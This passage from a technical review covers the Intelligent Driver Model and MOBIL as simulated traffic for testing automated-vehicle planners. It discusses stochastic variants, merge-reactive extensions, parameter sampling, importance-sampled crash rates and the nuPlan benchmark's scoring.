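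*Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2014) reports some of the clearest evidence against the IDM's assumption that drivers are perfectly consistent. In the experiment, 25 cars drove in a line along a 3.2-kilometre stretch of a suburban avenue in Hefei, China. The leader held a constant speed, set between 7 and 50 km/h for each run, and the others drove as they normally would, without overtaking. Satellite receivers recorded each car's position and speed ten times a second.

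In the IDM, a driver at a steady speed has exactly one equilibrium gap, but the real drivers did not keep to a single gap. One of them followed at about 25 km/h, first at a distance of around 15 metres and later at more than 30, although neither car's speed had changed much. Jiang and colleagues suggest that drivers may not care about the exact gap within a certain range, or that their preferred gap changes from time to time.

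They also measured the standard deviation of each car's speed. It increased along the line even though the leader's speed was nearly constant. When the leader drove at about 15 km/h, some cars near the back occasionally stopped. At the lowest speeds, the standard deviation grew almost linearly from car to car. At higher speeds, it grew in a concave curve, quickly over the first few cars and then more slowly. When Jiang and colleagues simulated the same line with the IDM and three other models, the curve was convex, growing slowly at first and faster later.

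The two shapes result from different ways a disturbance can grow from one driver to the next. If traffic is unstable and each driver amplifies the disturbance by 10%, it grows exponentially, so each driver adds more to it than the one ahead. If each driver instead passes the disturbance on unchanged and adds an independent error, the variances add up. The standard deviation then grows with the square root of the number of drivers, so the 25th driver adds much less to it than the second.

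Later studies found the concave pattern elsewhere. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) reports it in a second experiment, where drivers were told to follow closely, and finds no significant difference in speed variation between the two experiments. *Empirical analysis and simulation of the evolution concavity of traffic oscillations* (2015) fits a single concave curve to both the 25-car experiment and the NGSIM freeway recordings. The same pattern appeared in a line of 51 cars. *Common feature of concave growth pattern of oscillations* (2016) points out that, because speeds have physical limits, the straight lines seen in some cases would also have to bend downward in a longer platoon.

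Jiang and colleagues corrected the IDM by varying the desired time gap T at random. T took a new value between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds about every 7 seconds on average. The simulated curve became concave and matched the measurements closely. The other three models also produced concave curves after similar changes, but with larger errors.

In *The Intelligent Driver Model with Stochasticity*, Treiber and Kesting (2017) compared three possible causes of the fluctuations by switching on one at a time. The first was instability, which they controlled through the maximum acceleration a. The second was noise, a small random disturbance to the acceleration. The third was "action points", where a driver holds the acceleration constant until the IDM's calculated value has changed by more than a random threshold. The simulated drivers typically kept the same acceleration for 1 to 20 seconds, as real drivers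 do.

They fitted each mechanism to a Chinese platoon experiment with the leader at 30 km/h. Instability alone gave a convex curve even with its best setting, and that setting made traffic unrealistically unstable. Noise gave a concave curve close to the measured one, although the first few cars varied too much. Action points did slightly better. Both worked best when the traffic was on the border between stable and unstable. The choice of car-following model mattered little, since two other models with added noise also reproduced the pattern.

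This seems to conflict with the 2014 result, because Jiang and colleagues had already included some noise in their standard IDM and still got a convex curve. The amount of noise probably explains the difference. Jiang and colleagues give a range of ±0.2 m/s² for the other models, and if they drew a new value every 0.1 seconds, the noise was more than 200 times weaker than the intensity Treiber and Kesting needed. They also kept the acceleration parameter a at 0.73 m/s², which makes IDM traffic clearly unstable at most of the speeds in the experiment.

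The concave curve is good evidence that instability alone does not explain how disturbances grow. It is weaker evidence for any particular kind of randomness, since noise, action points and a changing T all reproduce it. *Stochastic factors and string stability of traffic flow* (2022) even mentions a model that produces the curve from driver and vehicle characteristics, with no explicit noise. Zhou and colleagues criticize the IDM by citing an analysis of the 25-car data in which reaction delay had a negligible effect on the growth. But the IDM has no reaction delay, so the finding supports leaving delay out, at least for this purpose.

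For a planner test, the size of the variation matters more than its cause. In the cut-in at 15 metres, B would brake at 0.2 m/s² if its T were 0.5 seconds and at 7.5 m/s² if its T were 1.9 seconds. A planner may pass or fail depending on when it cuts in, so the tester needs many runs to tell whether a planner is good or was just lucky.

### Cars that start too close together

The IDM's equation can also break down when a simulation places a car too close to its leader. *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* starts with a stationary car whose gap s is smaller than the standstill gap s₀. At zero speed, the acceleration is

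a · [1 − (s₀/s)²]

If a stationary car has s₀ set to 2 metres and a gap of 1.5 metres, the bracket equals −0.78 and the car starts to reverse. The equation reduces speed whenever the gap is too short, even if the car has already stopped. A real driver would wait for the leader to move away.

In another example, the gap is 1 metre, and the car's backward speed becomes infinite after about 1.06 seconds. The paper's equation uses the size of the speed without its sign, so a car that reverses faster than its desired speed counts as driving too fast. The equation then makes the car's velocity more negative, so it reverses even faster. Because the speed term contains a fourth power, the backward speed reaches infinity in a finite time, and the equation has no solution after that.

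That example uses a desired speed of only 1 m/s. The paper's more general proof also requires a very low desired speed, below about 1.2 m/s if s₀ and T have their values from 2000, so it does not cover normal traffic. With all the values from 2000 and a stationary leader, the infinite speed occurs only if the gap is a few centimetres. From a gap of 1 metre, the car reverses slowly until the gap is roughly 2 metres, so reversing is the more likely fault in practice.

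Cars that stay in one lane rarely get into these states, because their gaps change gradually and the model keeps them apart. A lane change replaces the leader in a single time step, and the new gap can be any size. MOBIL can allow a gap that is too small. If a car moves in 1 metre ahead of a stationary one, the IDM gives the stationary car an acceleration of −2.2 m/s², which is within a safety limit of 4 m/s², so the lane change goes ahead and the car behind reverses. On-ramps can create similar situations.

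Simulators such as SUMO usually cut off impossible values. This produces acceptable numbers, but the simulated car no longer follows the model's equation, so mathematical results about the model may not apply to it. *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* instead examines several changes to the equation itself:

- **Treat negative speeds as zero.** The car stands still, but the speed variable continues to fall in the background. It has to climb back to zero before the car can move, so the driver waits too long.
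- **Limit the braking as well.** The equation then always has a solution, but a car that cannot brake hard enough drives straight through its leader.
- **Stop the desired gap from falling below s₀.** This common modification prevents other errors, but a stationary car with too small a gap still reverses.
- **Fade out the gap term near zero speed.** The car no longer reverses and starts promptly. However, it never stops completely, and the proof that it keeps a safe distance requires a leader that never stops either. Someone also has to choose the fading function.
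- **Set the acceleration to zero when a stationary car has a gap below s₀.** The car waits and then starts normally. The equation has a unique solution provided the leader does not stop infinitely often, and the original model's minimum distance still holds.

The last change is the most attractive, since it needs no new parameter and anyone can understand it.

### What the repairs cost

The other repairs are more expensive. The table counts the parameters that each adds to the IDM.

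| Repair | Added parameters | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Zero acceleration at a standstill | 0 | – |
| Cruise-control version | 1 | coolness factor |
| Noise | 1 | strength of the random disturbance |
| Action points | 1 | largest threshold for changing acceleration |
| Randomly changing T | 2 | a range instead of one value, and how often T changes |
| Human Driver Model | 5 | reaction time, number of cars watched, size and duration of errors |

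The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how easy a model is to interpret. The cruise-control version adds one, but it makes B's braking harder to attribute to separate causes. When the ego vehicle merged 20 metres ahead of B at 23 m/s, the IDM gave 7.1 m/s², and an engineer could attribute more than half of this to the speed difference. The cruise-control version gives 1.8 m/s², and 1.6 if the speeds are equal, because the tanh function removes most of the braking the IDM calculated. However, B now brakes at about b in a mild cut-in, as the name "comfortable deceleration" suggests. For a tester who only wants to predict B's behaviour, this version is arguably easier to interpret than the original.

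Noise also needs only one parameter, its strength, but Treiber and colleagues admitted in 2006 that this parameter has no intuitive meaning. The Human Driver Model's reaction time and estimation errors are easier to understand but require more parameters. Action points may be the best compromise, because a tester can picture a driver who ignores small changes.

Any randomness also makes a model harder to fit to recordings. The original IDM produces one simulated drive for each set of parameters, which a researcher can compare directly with the recorded one, but a random model produces a different drive each time. Zhou and colleagues say that methods for fitting the random versions remain underdeveloped, partly because the noise is hard to separate from the effects of the other parameters. Researchers therefore tend to compare these versions with the IDM qualitatively.

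The complications add up when a programmer combines several repairs. Salles and colleagues did this for SUMO, using the cruise-control formula, estimation errors, action points and a more realistic way of starting from a standstill. Their model has 11 parameters beyond those in the standard versions. Two of them shape the acceleration curve as a car sets off, and neither describes anything a driver would recognise. The repairs also interfered with each other. Estimation errors and reaction times made cars jerk as they came to a stop, so Salles and colleagues added a rule that makes them stop slightly early. Long intervals between action points caused hard braking, which required another rule for reacting immediately in critical situations.

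They compared the resulting model with drone recordings of 540 cars setting off from a traffic light in Stuttgart. It reproduced the average speeds and accelerations better than the IDM did, but not how much individual drivers differed. They took the parameter values from earlier studies or chose them from first observations, and they tested only this situation. The comparison is therefore little evidence of whether the 11 parameters would improve B's behaviour in a merge.

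A tester who wants a more realistic merge can start with the cruise-control version and the standstill rule, which fix specific faults with little effort. Reaction time and randomness are worth adding when the test is meant to show how a planner handles drivers who react late or inconsistently. None of these changes makes B respond while the ego vehicle is still on the slip road, because they all use only information about vehicles ahead in B's own lane. Getting B to respond that early requires an extension designed for merging.

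## 2020 to 2024: using the models to generate test traffic

Even without such an extension, a tester can make IDM and MOBIL traffic harder to drive in by changing the parameters. The obvious method is to draw each simulated driver's values at random from a range the tester chooses. If the range includes short time gaps and low politeness, the ego vehicle will meet drivers who follow closely and cut in. Random draws also let the tester run thousands of different drives with little extra work.

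### Drawing drivers from an aggressive range

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* to test a safeguard, a program that overrides the planner when it predicts a collision. The ego vehicle drove on a three-lane motorway where the IDM and MOBIL controlled all other cars. The table compares the ranges with the aggressive driver that Kesting and colleagues suggested in 2008.

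| | Cao and colleagues | Aggressive driver (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Desired time gap T | 0.3–0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Standstill gap s₀ | 0.2–0.4 m | 1 m |
| Maximum acceleration a | 0.8–2.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Comfortable deceleration b | 1.0–3.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| Desired speed v₀ | 97–126 km/h | 140 km/h |
| Politeness p | 0.1–0.3 | – |

The time gap matters most, because MOBIL uses the car-following model to decide whether a lane change is safe. Suppose two cars are travelling at 27 m/s in neighbouring lanes, and one is about to move in front of the other. With values from the middle of these ranges and a safety limit of 4 m/s², MOBIL allows the change when the follower is 6 metres back, or less than a quarter of a second. With the parameter values from 2000, the follower had to be 17 metres back at a similar speed. The ego vehicle would face cut-ins this close if the simulator used the same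 aggressive values to predict its braking.

Cao and colleagues ran 15,000 drives of up to 30 seconds for each of six combinations of driving policy and safeguard. In two of the combinations, the ego vehicle stayed in its lane and its only emergency response was to brake. It had 61 collisions in about 7,200 kilometres with a standard safeguard and 54 with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither safeguard prevented every collision because cars in this traffic could cut in suddenly and then brake hard.

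Nobody would expect a collision every 120 kilometres on a real motorway. To estimate the rate in ordinary traffic, Cao and colleagues used importance sampling, which counts each simulated crash according to how likely its circumstances are on real roads:

crash rate = (1/N) · Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

N is the number of drives, and I is 1 for a drive that ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The probability of the drive's traffic is p on real roads and q in the simulation. If a kind of driver is a thousand times more common in the simulation than on the road, a crash with that driver counts as a thousandth of a crash. Weighting the 61 collisions this way reduced the rate from 8.5 per 1,000 kilometres to 8.0 per *million* kilometres.

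The correction can reverse the ranking of two planners. When the safeguard could also steer, a car that stayed in its lane had 66 collisions, and a car that changed lanes using the IDM and MOBIL with ordinary parameter values had 106. After the correction, the lane-changing car had the lower rate, 2.2 collisions per million kilometres compared with 4.1. Its crashes must have happened mostly in traffic that is especially rare on real roads. A tester who draws drivers from an aggressive range and compares only raw crash counts may therefore choose the worse planner.

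The new safeguard also had an advantage that it would not have on a road, because it was built with the equations that controlled the other cars, though not their parameters. It estimated the IDM and MOBIL parameters of each nearby car from its movements, then used the same two models to simulate what the car might do next. The test therefore shows how well the safeguard handles drivers who follow known equations with unknown parameters, which is much easier than handling drivers whose behavior does not follow those equations.

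Bernhard, Esterle and colleagues (2020) used *BARK*, an open-source simulator, to test what happens when a planner's assumptions about the traffic are wrong. In BARK, the same driver model can control the traffic, plan for the ego vehicle or predict other cars. The ego vehicle had to change lanes on a crowded city road. One planner searched through possible futures and assumed that other drivers followed the IDM with a time gap of 3 seconds. Another was trained by reinforcement learning in traffic with that time gap. They then shortened the actual time gap by 20, 40 and 80%, running 600 scenarios for each value. The collision rate rose as the gap shrank, and it rose faster for the planner trained by reinforcement learning.

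Part of the rise may occur simply because drivers with a time gap of 0.6 seconds leave less room for a lane change, even if the planner predicts them perfectly. Still, the experiment shows that parameter sampling is a useful way for developers to check, with little effort, whether a planner depends on one particular traffic setting.

### Traffic scenes from a few parameters

Testers can also estimate the parameter range from recordings. Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering*, began with many candidate parameter sets for each recorded driver. Their program used each set to predict the car's position one step later, then drew a new collection of sets, favouring those whose predictions were close to the car's real position. It repeated this for the rest of the recording. This gives a range of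 plausible values for each driver, and a tester can combine the ranges of many drivers and draw new values from them.

On Californian freeways, the positions of cars simulated this way were off by 5.9 metres after five seconds, compared with 27.8 metres for the IDM with standard values. But cars simulated at constant speed were off by only 6.2 metres there, and on German motorways they were off by 2.4 metres, compared with 8.0 for the fitted IDM. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had fitted only the desired speed and the amount of random noise, and they suspect that the fixed gap values caused the poor result.

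They also used the IDM with noise to create two scenes of 16 cars each, choosing the parameters by hand with earlier studies as a guide. Each driver's values varied randomly around these averages:

| | Congested | Free-flowing |
|---|---|---|
| Desired speed | 16 m/s | 29 m/s |
| Desired time gap | 1.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Standstill gap | 3 m | 5 m |
| Maximum acceleration | 1.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| Comfortable deceleration | 9 m/s² | 9 m/s² |

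As intended, the cars stayed close together in the congested scene and soon spread out in the other. In the congested scene, half of the cars visible at the start were still in view after 45 seconds. Few other kinds of model would let a tester produce such different scenes by changing a handful of numbers.

However, these parameter values describe the scenes better than they describe the drivers. Hardly anyone wants to follow at five seconds, and a lane where everyone did could carry at most 720 cars per hour. Treiber and colleagues had used a five-second gap in 2000 to represent a closed lane. Traffic in the free-flowing scene keeps moving only because there are so few cars. The scene also began with sharp braking as the drivers opened up their five-second gaps, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues concede is not very realistic. They recommend letting the traffic settle first or starting the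 cars further apart.

The parameters control how fast and how close together the cars drive. A planner can handle both scenes by following its lane, so neither is complex enough that it has to anticipate or negotiate.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested realism with 10 videos of cars merging. Some videos replayed recorded traffic, and the others showed cars controlled by an extended IDM. The extension adds a cooperation parameter that ranges from 0, where a driver ignores merging cars until they are in the lane, to 1, where the driver slows down to let them in. With full cooperation, the simulated traffic almost stopped. Fitting the parameter to recordings gave more realistic speeds.

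The 21 people who watched the videos judged whether each was real, and were right 55.71% of the time. (The paper's table contains 213 answers, although 21 people judging 10 videos would give 210.) Guessing would do at least this well about 6% of the time, so the viewers could hardly tell the difference. This is weak evidence that the traffic is suitable for testing a planner, because a planner may depend on details of timing that a viewer would not notice.

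### Behaviour that no parameter setting can produce

Changing a parameter changes how strongly a simulated driver responds, but not what the driver responds to or can do. The IDM outputs only an acceleration along the lane, and MOBIL outputs only a decision to stay, move left or move right. Neither model has a variable for the car's position within its lane, so together they cannot make a car swerve around a pothole or edge towards the line to get past a parked van. Queiroz and colleagues list using the available road space to get around obstacles among the things that traffic models of this kind cannot represent.

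Slowing down to let in a car that is signalling is impossible for a different reason. The IDM can make a car slow down, but its inputs do not include indicators or cars in other lanes, and politeness affects only lane changes. If a tester gave car B a time gap of three seconds to imitate a considerate driver, B would leave more than 75 metres in front of it at 25 m/s, and the ego vehicle could merge easily. But B would always leave this space, so the planner would never have to determine whether B was going to let it in.

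Misjudging a gap is a less clear case. If a driver always takes the gap to be k times its true size, the gap term in the IDM becomes (s\*/(ks))². This is the same as the gap term of a driver who judges gaps accurately but whose s₀ and T are divided by k and whose b is multiplied by k². With the parameter values from 2000, a driver who overestimates every gap by half behaves like an accurate driver with a standstill gap of 1.3 metres, a time gap of 1.1 seconds and a comfortable deceleration of 3.8 m/s². Drawing parameters at random can therefore produce drivers who constantly misjudge distances, but they are indistinguishable from drivers who like to follow closely, and they still stop in time if their brakes are strong enough.

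The more dangerous errors are isolated mistakes by careful drivers, such as pulling out in front of a motorcycle that is closer than it looks. Parameters that stay fixed throughout a drive cannot produce these mistakes. The Human Driver Model can, because its errors change over time, but using it requires changing the equations.

Importance sampling cannot correct for missing behaviour either. It can reduce the weight of crashes that happen too often in the simulation, but the estimate leaves out any kind of crash that never happens there, however common it is on the road.

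Many simple drivers can create complicated situations together. Cao and colleagues, for example, used two simple models to produce a cut-in followed by hard braking, which is difficult to handle. But how well the ego vehicle does in such traffic depends mainly on how quickly it reacts. It cannot influence a driver in the next lane by signalling or moving towards the line, so a planner that is good at this gains no advantage.

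### Adding scripted triggers

A script can also supply the missing behaviour. A tester can specify that a car moves half a metre to the left, or slows down to open a gap, when the ego vehicle is 30 metres away. Queiroz and colleagues describe scenario languages in which such a trigger sets a car's position and speed directly, and others in which it starts the car on a predefined path.

Predefined paths are too rigid for most purposes. Queiroz and colleagues tried to build 18 types of situation that often precede two-vehicle crashes, taken from a catalogue by the US road-safety agency NHTSA. Only 4 were practical with predefined paths. In the other 14, a car's path or speed had to depend on what the ego vehicle did. In one of these, a parked car pulls out just as the ego vehicle arrives. With a predefined path, the parked car pulls out well ahead, causing no conflict, if the ego vehicle slows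 down earlier than the tester expected. If the ego vehicle arrives a little too soon, the parked car may drive into its side, which no planner could prevent.

Their own simulated driver follows a decision tree written by the tester and continually replans its path to reach a specified target, such as a cut-in with a certain gap. It could produce all 18 situations except for one variant that required a U-turn. Such scripts give testers the control that Queiroz and colleagues find lacking in traffic models, and they are probably the best tool for checking a planner against a list of known dangers.

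However, the scenario then comes from the script, and the IDM only drives the car before and after the scripted part. The tester has to think of every difficult situation in advance, so the test is unlikely to reveal an unexpected one. A script also contains no information about how often drivers behave this way or how they would respond if the planner did something unusual. A tester can learn something about the planner when it fails such a test, but the failure is not evidence that IDM and MOBIL traffic is demanding.

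### IDM and MOBIL cars among recorded drivers

Bernhard and colleagues put the two models into a recording of dense traffic in Germany, in which drivers negotiate a merge of two lanes by taking turns. They replaced one or more of the recorded drivers with simulated ones and let the other cars follow their recorded paths. The desired speed was 5 m/s, the time gap 1 second, and both the maximum acceleration and the comfortable deceleration 1.7 m/s². Only the standstill gap varied, from 2 to 5 metres.

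Most runs ended in a collision. The IDM on its own was used only for cars that did not have to change lanes, and it collided in 10 of 12 runs. MOBIL, with the IDM controlling speed, collided in 24 of 28. A planner that searched through possible futures, using the IDM to predict the other cars, also collided in 24 of 28.

The successful IDM runs were those in which a single car had to let others in and had a standstill gap of 4 or 5 metres. The likely reason is that this setting happened to leave enough room for another car, since the simulated driver did not decide to let anyone in. Under the IDM equation, a car with these settings travelling at 3 m/s follows at about 5.4 metres if its standstill gap is 2 metres and at 8.6 metres if it is 5. A car about 5 metres long fits into the 8.6-metre gap but hardly into the 5.4-metre one.

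Bernhard and colleagues similarly attribute the failures to the two models not predicting what others are about to do and having no rule for keeping the zipper order. When a MOBIL car's standstill gap was too small, it accelerated and changed lanes ahead of the car it should have followed. Even when the lane change succeeded, the cars were then in the wrong order and later collided. MOBIL also avoided some collisions by moving a car to the other lane, which changed the scenario without affecting the collision count.

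The experiment was harder than real traffic in one respect, because the replayed cars could not brake for a simulated car that merged out of order. Even a good driver might have failed by merging one position earlier than the person in the recording. Bernhard and colleagues also did not try to tune the other parameters. The result is therefore good evidence that the IDM and MOBIL don't reproduce the order and timing of a real zipper merge, but it doesn't establish that cars would collide if all of them used these models.

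### MR-IDM: braking for a car in the next lane

In *MR-IDM*, Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2023), who worked mainly at Honda's US research institute, tried to correct the most important fault in the merge, which is that B ignores the ego vehicle until it enters B's lane. They wanted a model with few parameters, each of which a tester could understand. They equipped a minivan with laser scanners and cameras, and an expert driver merged more than 2,400 times at 16 American on-ramps, in traffic ranging from free-flowing to rush-hour jams. After filtering, 401 merges remained.

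MR-IDM stands for Merge Reactive Intelligent Driver Model. It uses the cruise-control version of the IDM, the one that avoids overreacting to cut-ins. B calculates an acceleration for the car ahead in its own lane and another for the merging car, then uses whichever requires more braking. For the merging car, it replaces the distance with an *effective* distance based on how large the car appears to B's driver. If the rear of the car has width W and takes up an angle θ in the driver's view, the effective distance is

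s_eff = W / (2 · tan(θ/2))

The effective distance of a car in the next lane is how far directly ahead it would have to be to look equally wide to the driver behind. The rear of the car looks narrower because the driver sees it at an angle, so the effective distance is longer than the real one. If the ego vehicle is 1.8 metres wide, 3.5 metres to the side and 15 metres ahead of B's driver, the effective distance is 15.8 metres. It is 7.4 metres when the ego vehicle is 5 metres ahead, and 12.5 metres when it is 1 metre ahead, where the driver can hardly see its rear.

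With both cars at 25 m/s and the parameter values from 2000, B would brake at about 1.7 m/s² for an ego vehicle 15 metres ahead that is still on the slip road. One new parameter, ζ, multiplies the sideways distance, so a driver with a high ζ reacts less. In this example, tripling ζ reduces the braking only to 1.4 m/s², because the cruise-control formula already limits how hard B brakes.

Holley and colleagues fitted several models to the speeds of the main-lane cars, from the start of each merge to three seconds after it. The cruise-control version of the IDM had an average error 65% lower than the original's, and MR-IDM reduced the remaining error by 15%. So most of the improvement came from braking less sharply once the merging car was in the lane, which Kesting and colleagues had made possible in 2009, rather than from reacting earlier.

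They also tried using MOBIL's incentive criterion to shift B's response gradually from the car ahead to the merging car. This was no better than the original IDM. The criterion did not reliably produce a smooth shift, and the IDM's hard braking at short distances could outweigh it.

The 15% may slightly overstate MR-IDM's advantage, because Holley and colleagues fitted the parameters separately to each merge and measured the error on that same merge. MR-IDM also has one more parameter than the cruise-control version, which makes a close fit easier. Their data include only merges in which the driver in B's position yielded. The model can vary how strongly B reacts, but it cannot make B speed up to keep the ego vehicle out, which some drivers do and a planner has to expect.

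*Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* (2024), by several of the same researchers, combines MR-IDM with MOBIL. Under MOBIL alone, a driver on the highway had no reason to change lanes to make room for a merging car. When MR-IDM supplies the accelerations, the driver expects to brake for the merging car, so staying in the lane becomes a disadvantage. In recordings of on-ramps in the United States and Germany, only 3.3% of about 4,100 drivers who had a car merging in front of them changed lanes. Because so few did, one setting could not reproduce both groups, and the researchers used separate settings for drivers who stay and drivers who change lanes.

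### GAP-IDM: lining up with a gap

MR-IDM improves the drivers already on the motorway. Fischer, Bührle and Stiller, in *Gap Approaching Intelligent Driver Model for Interactive Simulation of Merging Scenarios*, worked on the driver who wants to join them. In their model, GAP-IDM, this driver speeds up or slows down to reach a gap, where a MOBIL driver can only wait for one. It adds a term to the IDM for the vehicle behind the gap:

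dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*_f/s_f)² + (s\*_r/s_r)²]

The subscript f refers to the vehicle in front and r to the vehicle behind. If there are several vehicles in front, including the leader in the driver's own lane, the model uses the one that requires the most braking. The same rule applies to vehicles behind.

Suppose a five-metre car is travelling at 15 m/s beside the middle of a 30-metre gap, 12.5 metres from the vehicle at either end. Fischer and colleagues' values give it a desired gap of 17 metres. Under the ordinary IDM, the car would brake at about 4 m/s² and drop back towards the rear vehicle. In GAP-IDM the two terms cancel, so the car can stay beside a gap that is smaller than it would normally accept.

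The equation still fails if the car has to fall in behind a vehicle that is beside it or slightly further back, because the distance is then zero or negative. An earlier model replaced such distances with a tiny positive number, which made the car brake as hard as it could. Fischer and colleagues instead made the car follow an imaginary vehicle. This vehicle starts at a comfortable distance ahead, 17 metres in the example, and moves until it coincides with the real vehicle after a chosen time, such as 8 seconds, so the car drops back gently. They also tested a simpler method, a smooth formula that turns any distance into a positive one.

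They ran 1,000 simulations with the car starting near the front of the gap and 1,000 with it starting near the rear. When the car started near the front, its mean squared acceleration was about a tenth of that with the earlier model, but it took longer to reach the gap. They repeated the test on a lane that was about to end. The car always reached the gap in time with the imaginary vehicle, but failed to in about 2% of runs with the smooth formula.

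These results show that the driving is smooth but not that it is realistic, because Fischer and colleagues left the comparison with recorded merges for later work. The model also has no rule for choosing a gap, so a programmer has to add one, and that rule largely determines whether the simulated driver is timid or pushy in a merge.

### Measuring safety with drivers who do not crash

In all these extensions, the IDM's braking term still serves to prevent collisions, which limits what a test can reveal about risk. Most crashes happen when one driver makes a mistake and another fails to compensate. But if the planner pulls out too late, the IDM driver behind it brakes immediately and as hard as necessary, and the IDM driver ahead never brakes without a reason. The planner's mistakes therefore have few consequences, and it rarely has to deal with mistakes by other drivers.

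Zhou and colleagues see the same property as an advantage in driver-assistance systems, where the IDM controls a real car, but they judge that it makes the model unsuitable for evaluating safety when IDM cars make up the traffic.

A tester can cause crashes by limiting the brakes, adding noise and choosing very short time gaps, as Cao and colleagues did. But the number of crashes then depends on how short the gaps are and how much noise is added. Importance sampling can correct for this only if the tester knows how common such drivers are and the model represents the way real crashes happen.

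Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, compared IDM traffic with traffic simulated from recorded driving. They collected about 8,200 hours of motorway driving data from cars that the University of Michigan had equipped with sensors, and tabulated how often drivers in a given situation chose each possible action. For car-following, the situation was defined by the driver's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the speed difference. The possible actions were a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². At every step, the simulator looks up the situation and draws an action at random, using the recorded frequencies as probabilities.

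The simulated speeds soon drifted away from the recorded ones because small errors in the tables accumulated. Yan and colleagues corrected this with some mathematics for random processes. Let π be the share of time that cars spend at each speed, and P the probabilities of changing from one speed to another. In the long run, the shares satisfy

πP = π

They set π to the recorded shares and searched for the smallest changes to the tables that made this equation true. The results below use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the simulated and recorded distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

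| Traffic | Speed | Distance to vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.755 | 0.659 |
| Wiedemann model | 0.629 | 0.691 |
| Recorded frequencies | 0.786 | 0.237 |
| Recorded frequencies, corrected | 0.147 | 0.197 |

The low value for speed is expected because the correction forces the speeds to match. The distances and lane changes are better evidence. Simulated drivers changed lanes every 4.86 kilometres on average, compared with 4.45 in an earlier study of real drivers. The comparison with the IDM is somewhat unfair because Yan and colleagues gave it one set of fitted parameters for all drivers. Drawing different values for each driver would have spread out the IDM's speeds and distances.

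They then tested an automated car for five million runs of 400 metres in each kind of traffic. In the IDM traffic it had no accidents, which would be strong statistical evidence that the car has fewer than one accident in 1.6 million runs. In the new traffic, the same car had 276 accidents, or one in about 18,000 runs. The IDM and MOBIL also controlled the tested car, so every vehicle in the IDM test followed collision-free models and an accident was very unlikely.

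The accuracy of the higher rate is less certain. The 276 accidents happened over two million kilometres, or 138 per million. Cao and colleagues had estimated between 1.4 and 2.2 per million kilometres in natural traffic for a car that also used the IDM and MOBIL. Their car had different settings and a safeguard, but these may not explain a difference of more than sixtyfold. Yan and colleagues checked the speeds, distances and lane changes in their traffic against real driving, but not the accidents.

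They also had to keep the IDM and MOBIL as a fallback for situations missing from the recordings. Many of these situations are probably dangerous, because drivers seldom get close to a crash. The new traffic may therefore be most like IDM traffic just before an accident, when realism matters most.

In the tables, as in the IDM, a driver following another car responds only to that car, so B would still ignore an ego vehicle on the slip road. The merging car's position could in principle be added to the tables, but distinguishing ten positions would require ten times as many entries, with a tenth as many recordings for each on average. A neural network can avoid this problem because it learns from similar situations as well as identical ones. In 2025, Hagedorn and colleagues replaced the IDM in nuPlan with such learned traffic agents.

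## 2021 to 2024: the IDM becomes the standard traffic in planner benchmarks

In nuPlan, the benchmark that Hagedorn and colleagues modified, the IDM controlled the vehicles around the ego vehicle (IDM traffic). It also drove the ego vehicle as one of the planners under test (an IDM planner). A good score for an IDM planner is not evidence that IDM traffic is realistic.

### Recorded driving and a score out of 100

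nuPlan takes its scenes from 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Human drivers did all of it, partly on routes typical of a driverless taxi, such as those between the hotels and casinos of Las Vegas. Karnchanachari and colleagues left out night driving and heavy rain, which would have made it harder to label the surrounding vehicles accurately. They then searched the recordings for 73 types of situation, such as starting a left turn or waiting for a pedestrian to cross.

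A closed-loop run lasts 15 seconds. The simulator puts the ego vehicle where the recorded car was and gives the planner a route, a detailed map and the positions of the other road users, so the planner does not have to interpret camera images. The other vehicles follow their recordings in the non-reactive mode and the IDM in the reactive mode.

Each run gets a score between 0 and 1, which researchers usually multiply by 100:

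score = M · (5C + 5P + 4L + 2K) / 16

C is 1 if the ego vehicle is always more than 0.95 seconds from a collision, assuming everyone keeps a constant speed and direction, and 0 otherwise. P is the distance it covers along the route as a share of the distance the human driver covered. L measures how well it keeps to the speed limit, and K is 1 if the ride is comfortable. The multiplier M is normally 1, but drops to 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, leaves the drivable area, drives more than 6 metres against oncoming traffic, or covers less than a fifth of the human's distance. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues list these thresholds in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*.

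Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics reward conservative driving. A car that covers only half the human's distance but does everything else right scores (5 + 2.5 + 4 + 2)/16, or 84 out of 100. Suppose the ego vehicle on the slip road can either hang back and get this score or try to merge, where a clean merge scores 100 and a collision 0. Trying to merge gives a higher expected score only if it succeeds more than 84% of the time.

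nuPlan's rules for assigning fault in collisions also discourage lane changes. The planner is not at fault when another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind, but it is at fault for a side collision that happens while the ego vehicle is straddling two lanes.

### How the IDM traffic finds its leader

The IDM needs a leader and a gap. On a single-lane road both are obvious, but at a city junction the simulator first has to work out which vehicle is the leader. nuPlan's reactive mode does this as follows:

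1. The simulator places each vehicle at its recorded position and speed.
2. It searches the map for a path ahead of the vehicle, which will follow the centreline of that path.
3. It lays a strip along the centreline, as wide as the vehicle, and looks for objects that overlap the strip. The nearest one is the leader.
4. It measures the distance between the closest points of the two vehicles and uses the IDM to calculate the acceleration.
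5. It moves the vehicle along the centreline for one time step, does the same for all the others, and repeats the process until the run ends.

Without the strip, the simulator would often choose a car in the next lane, because that car may be the nearest object.

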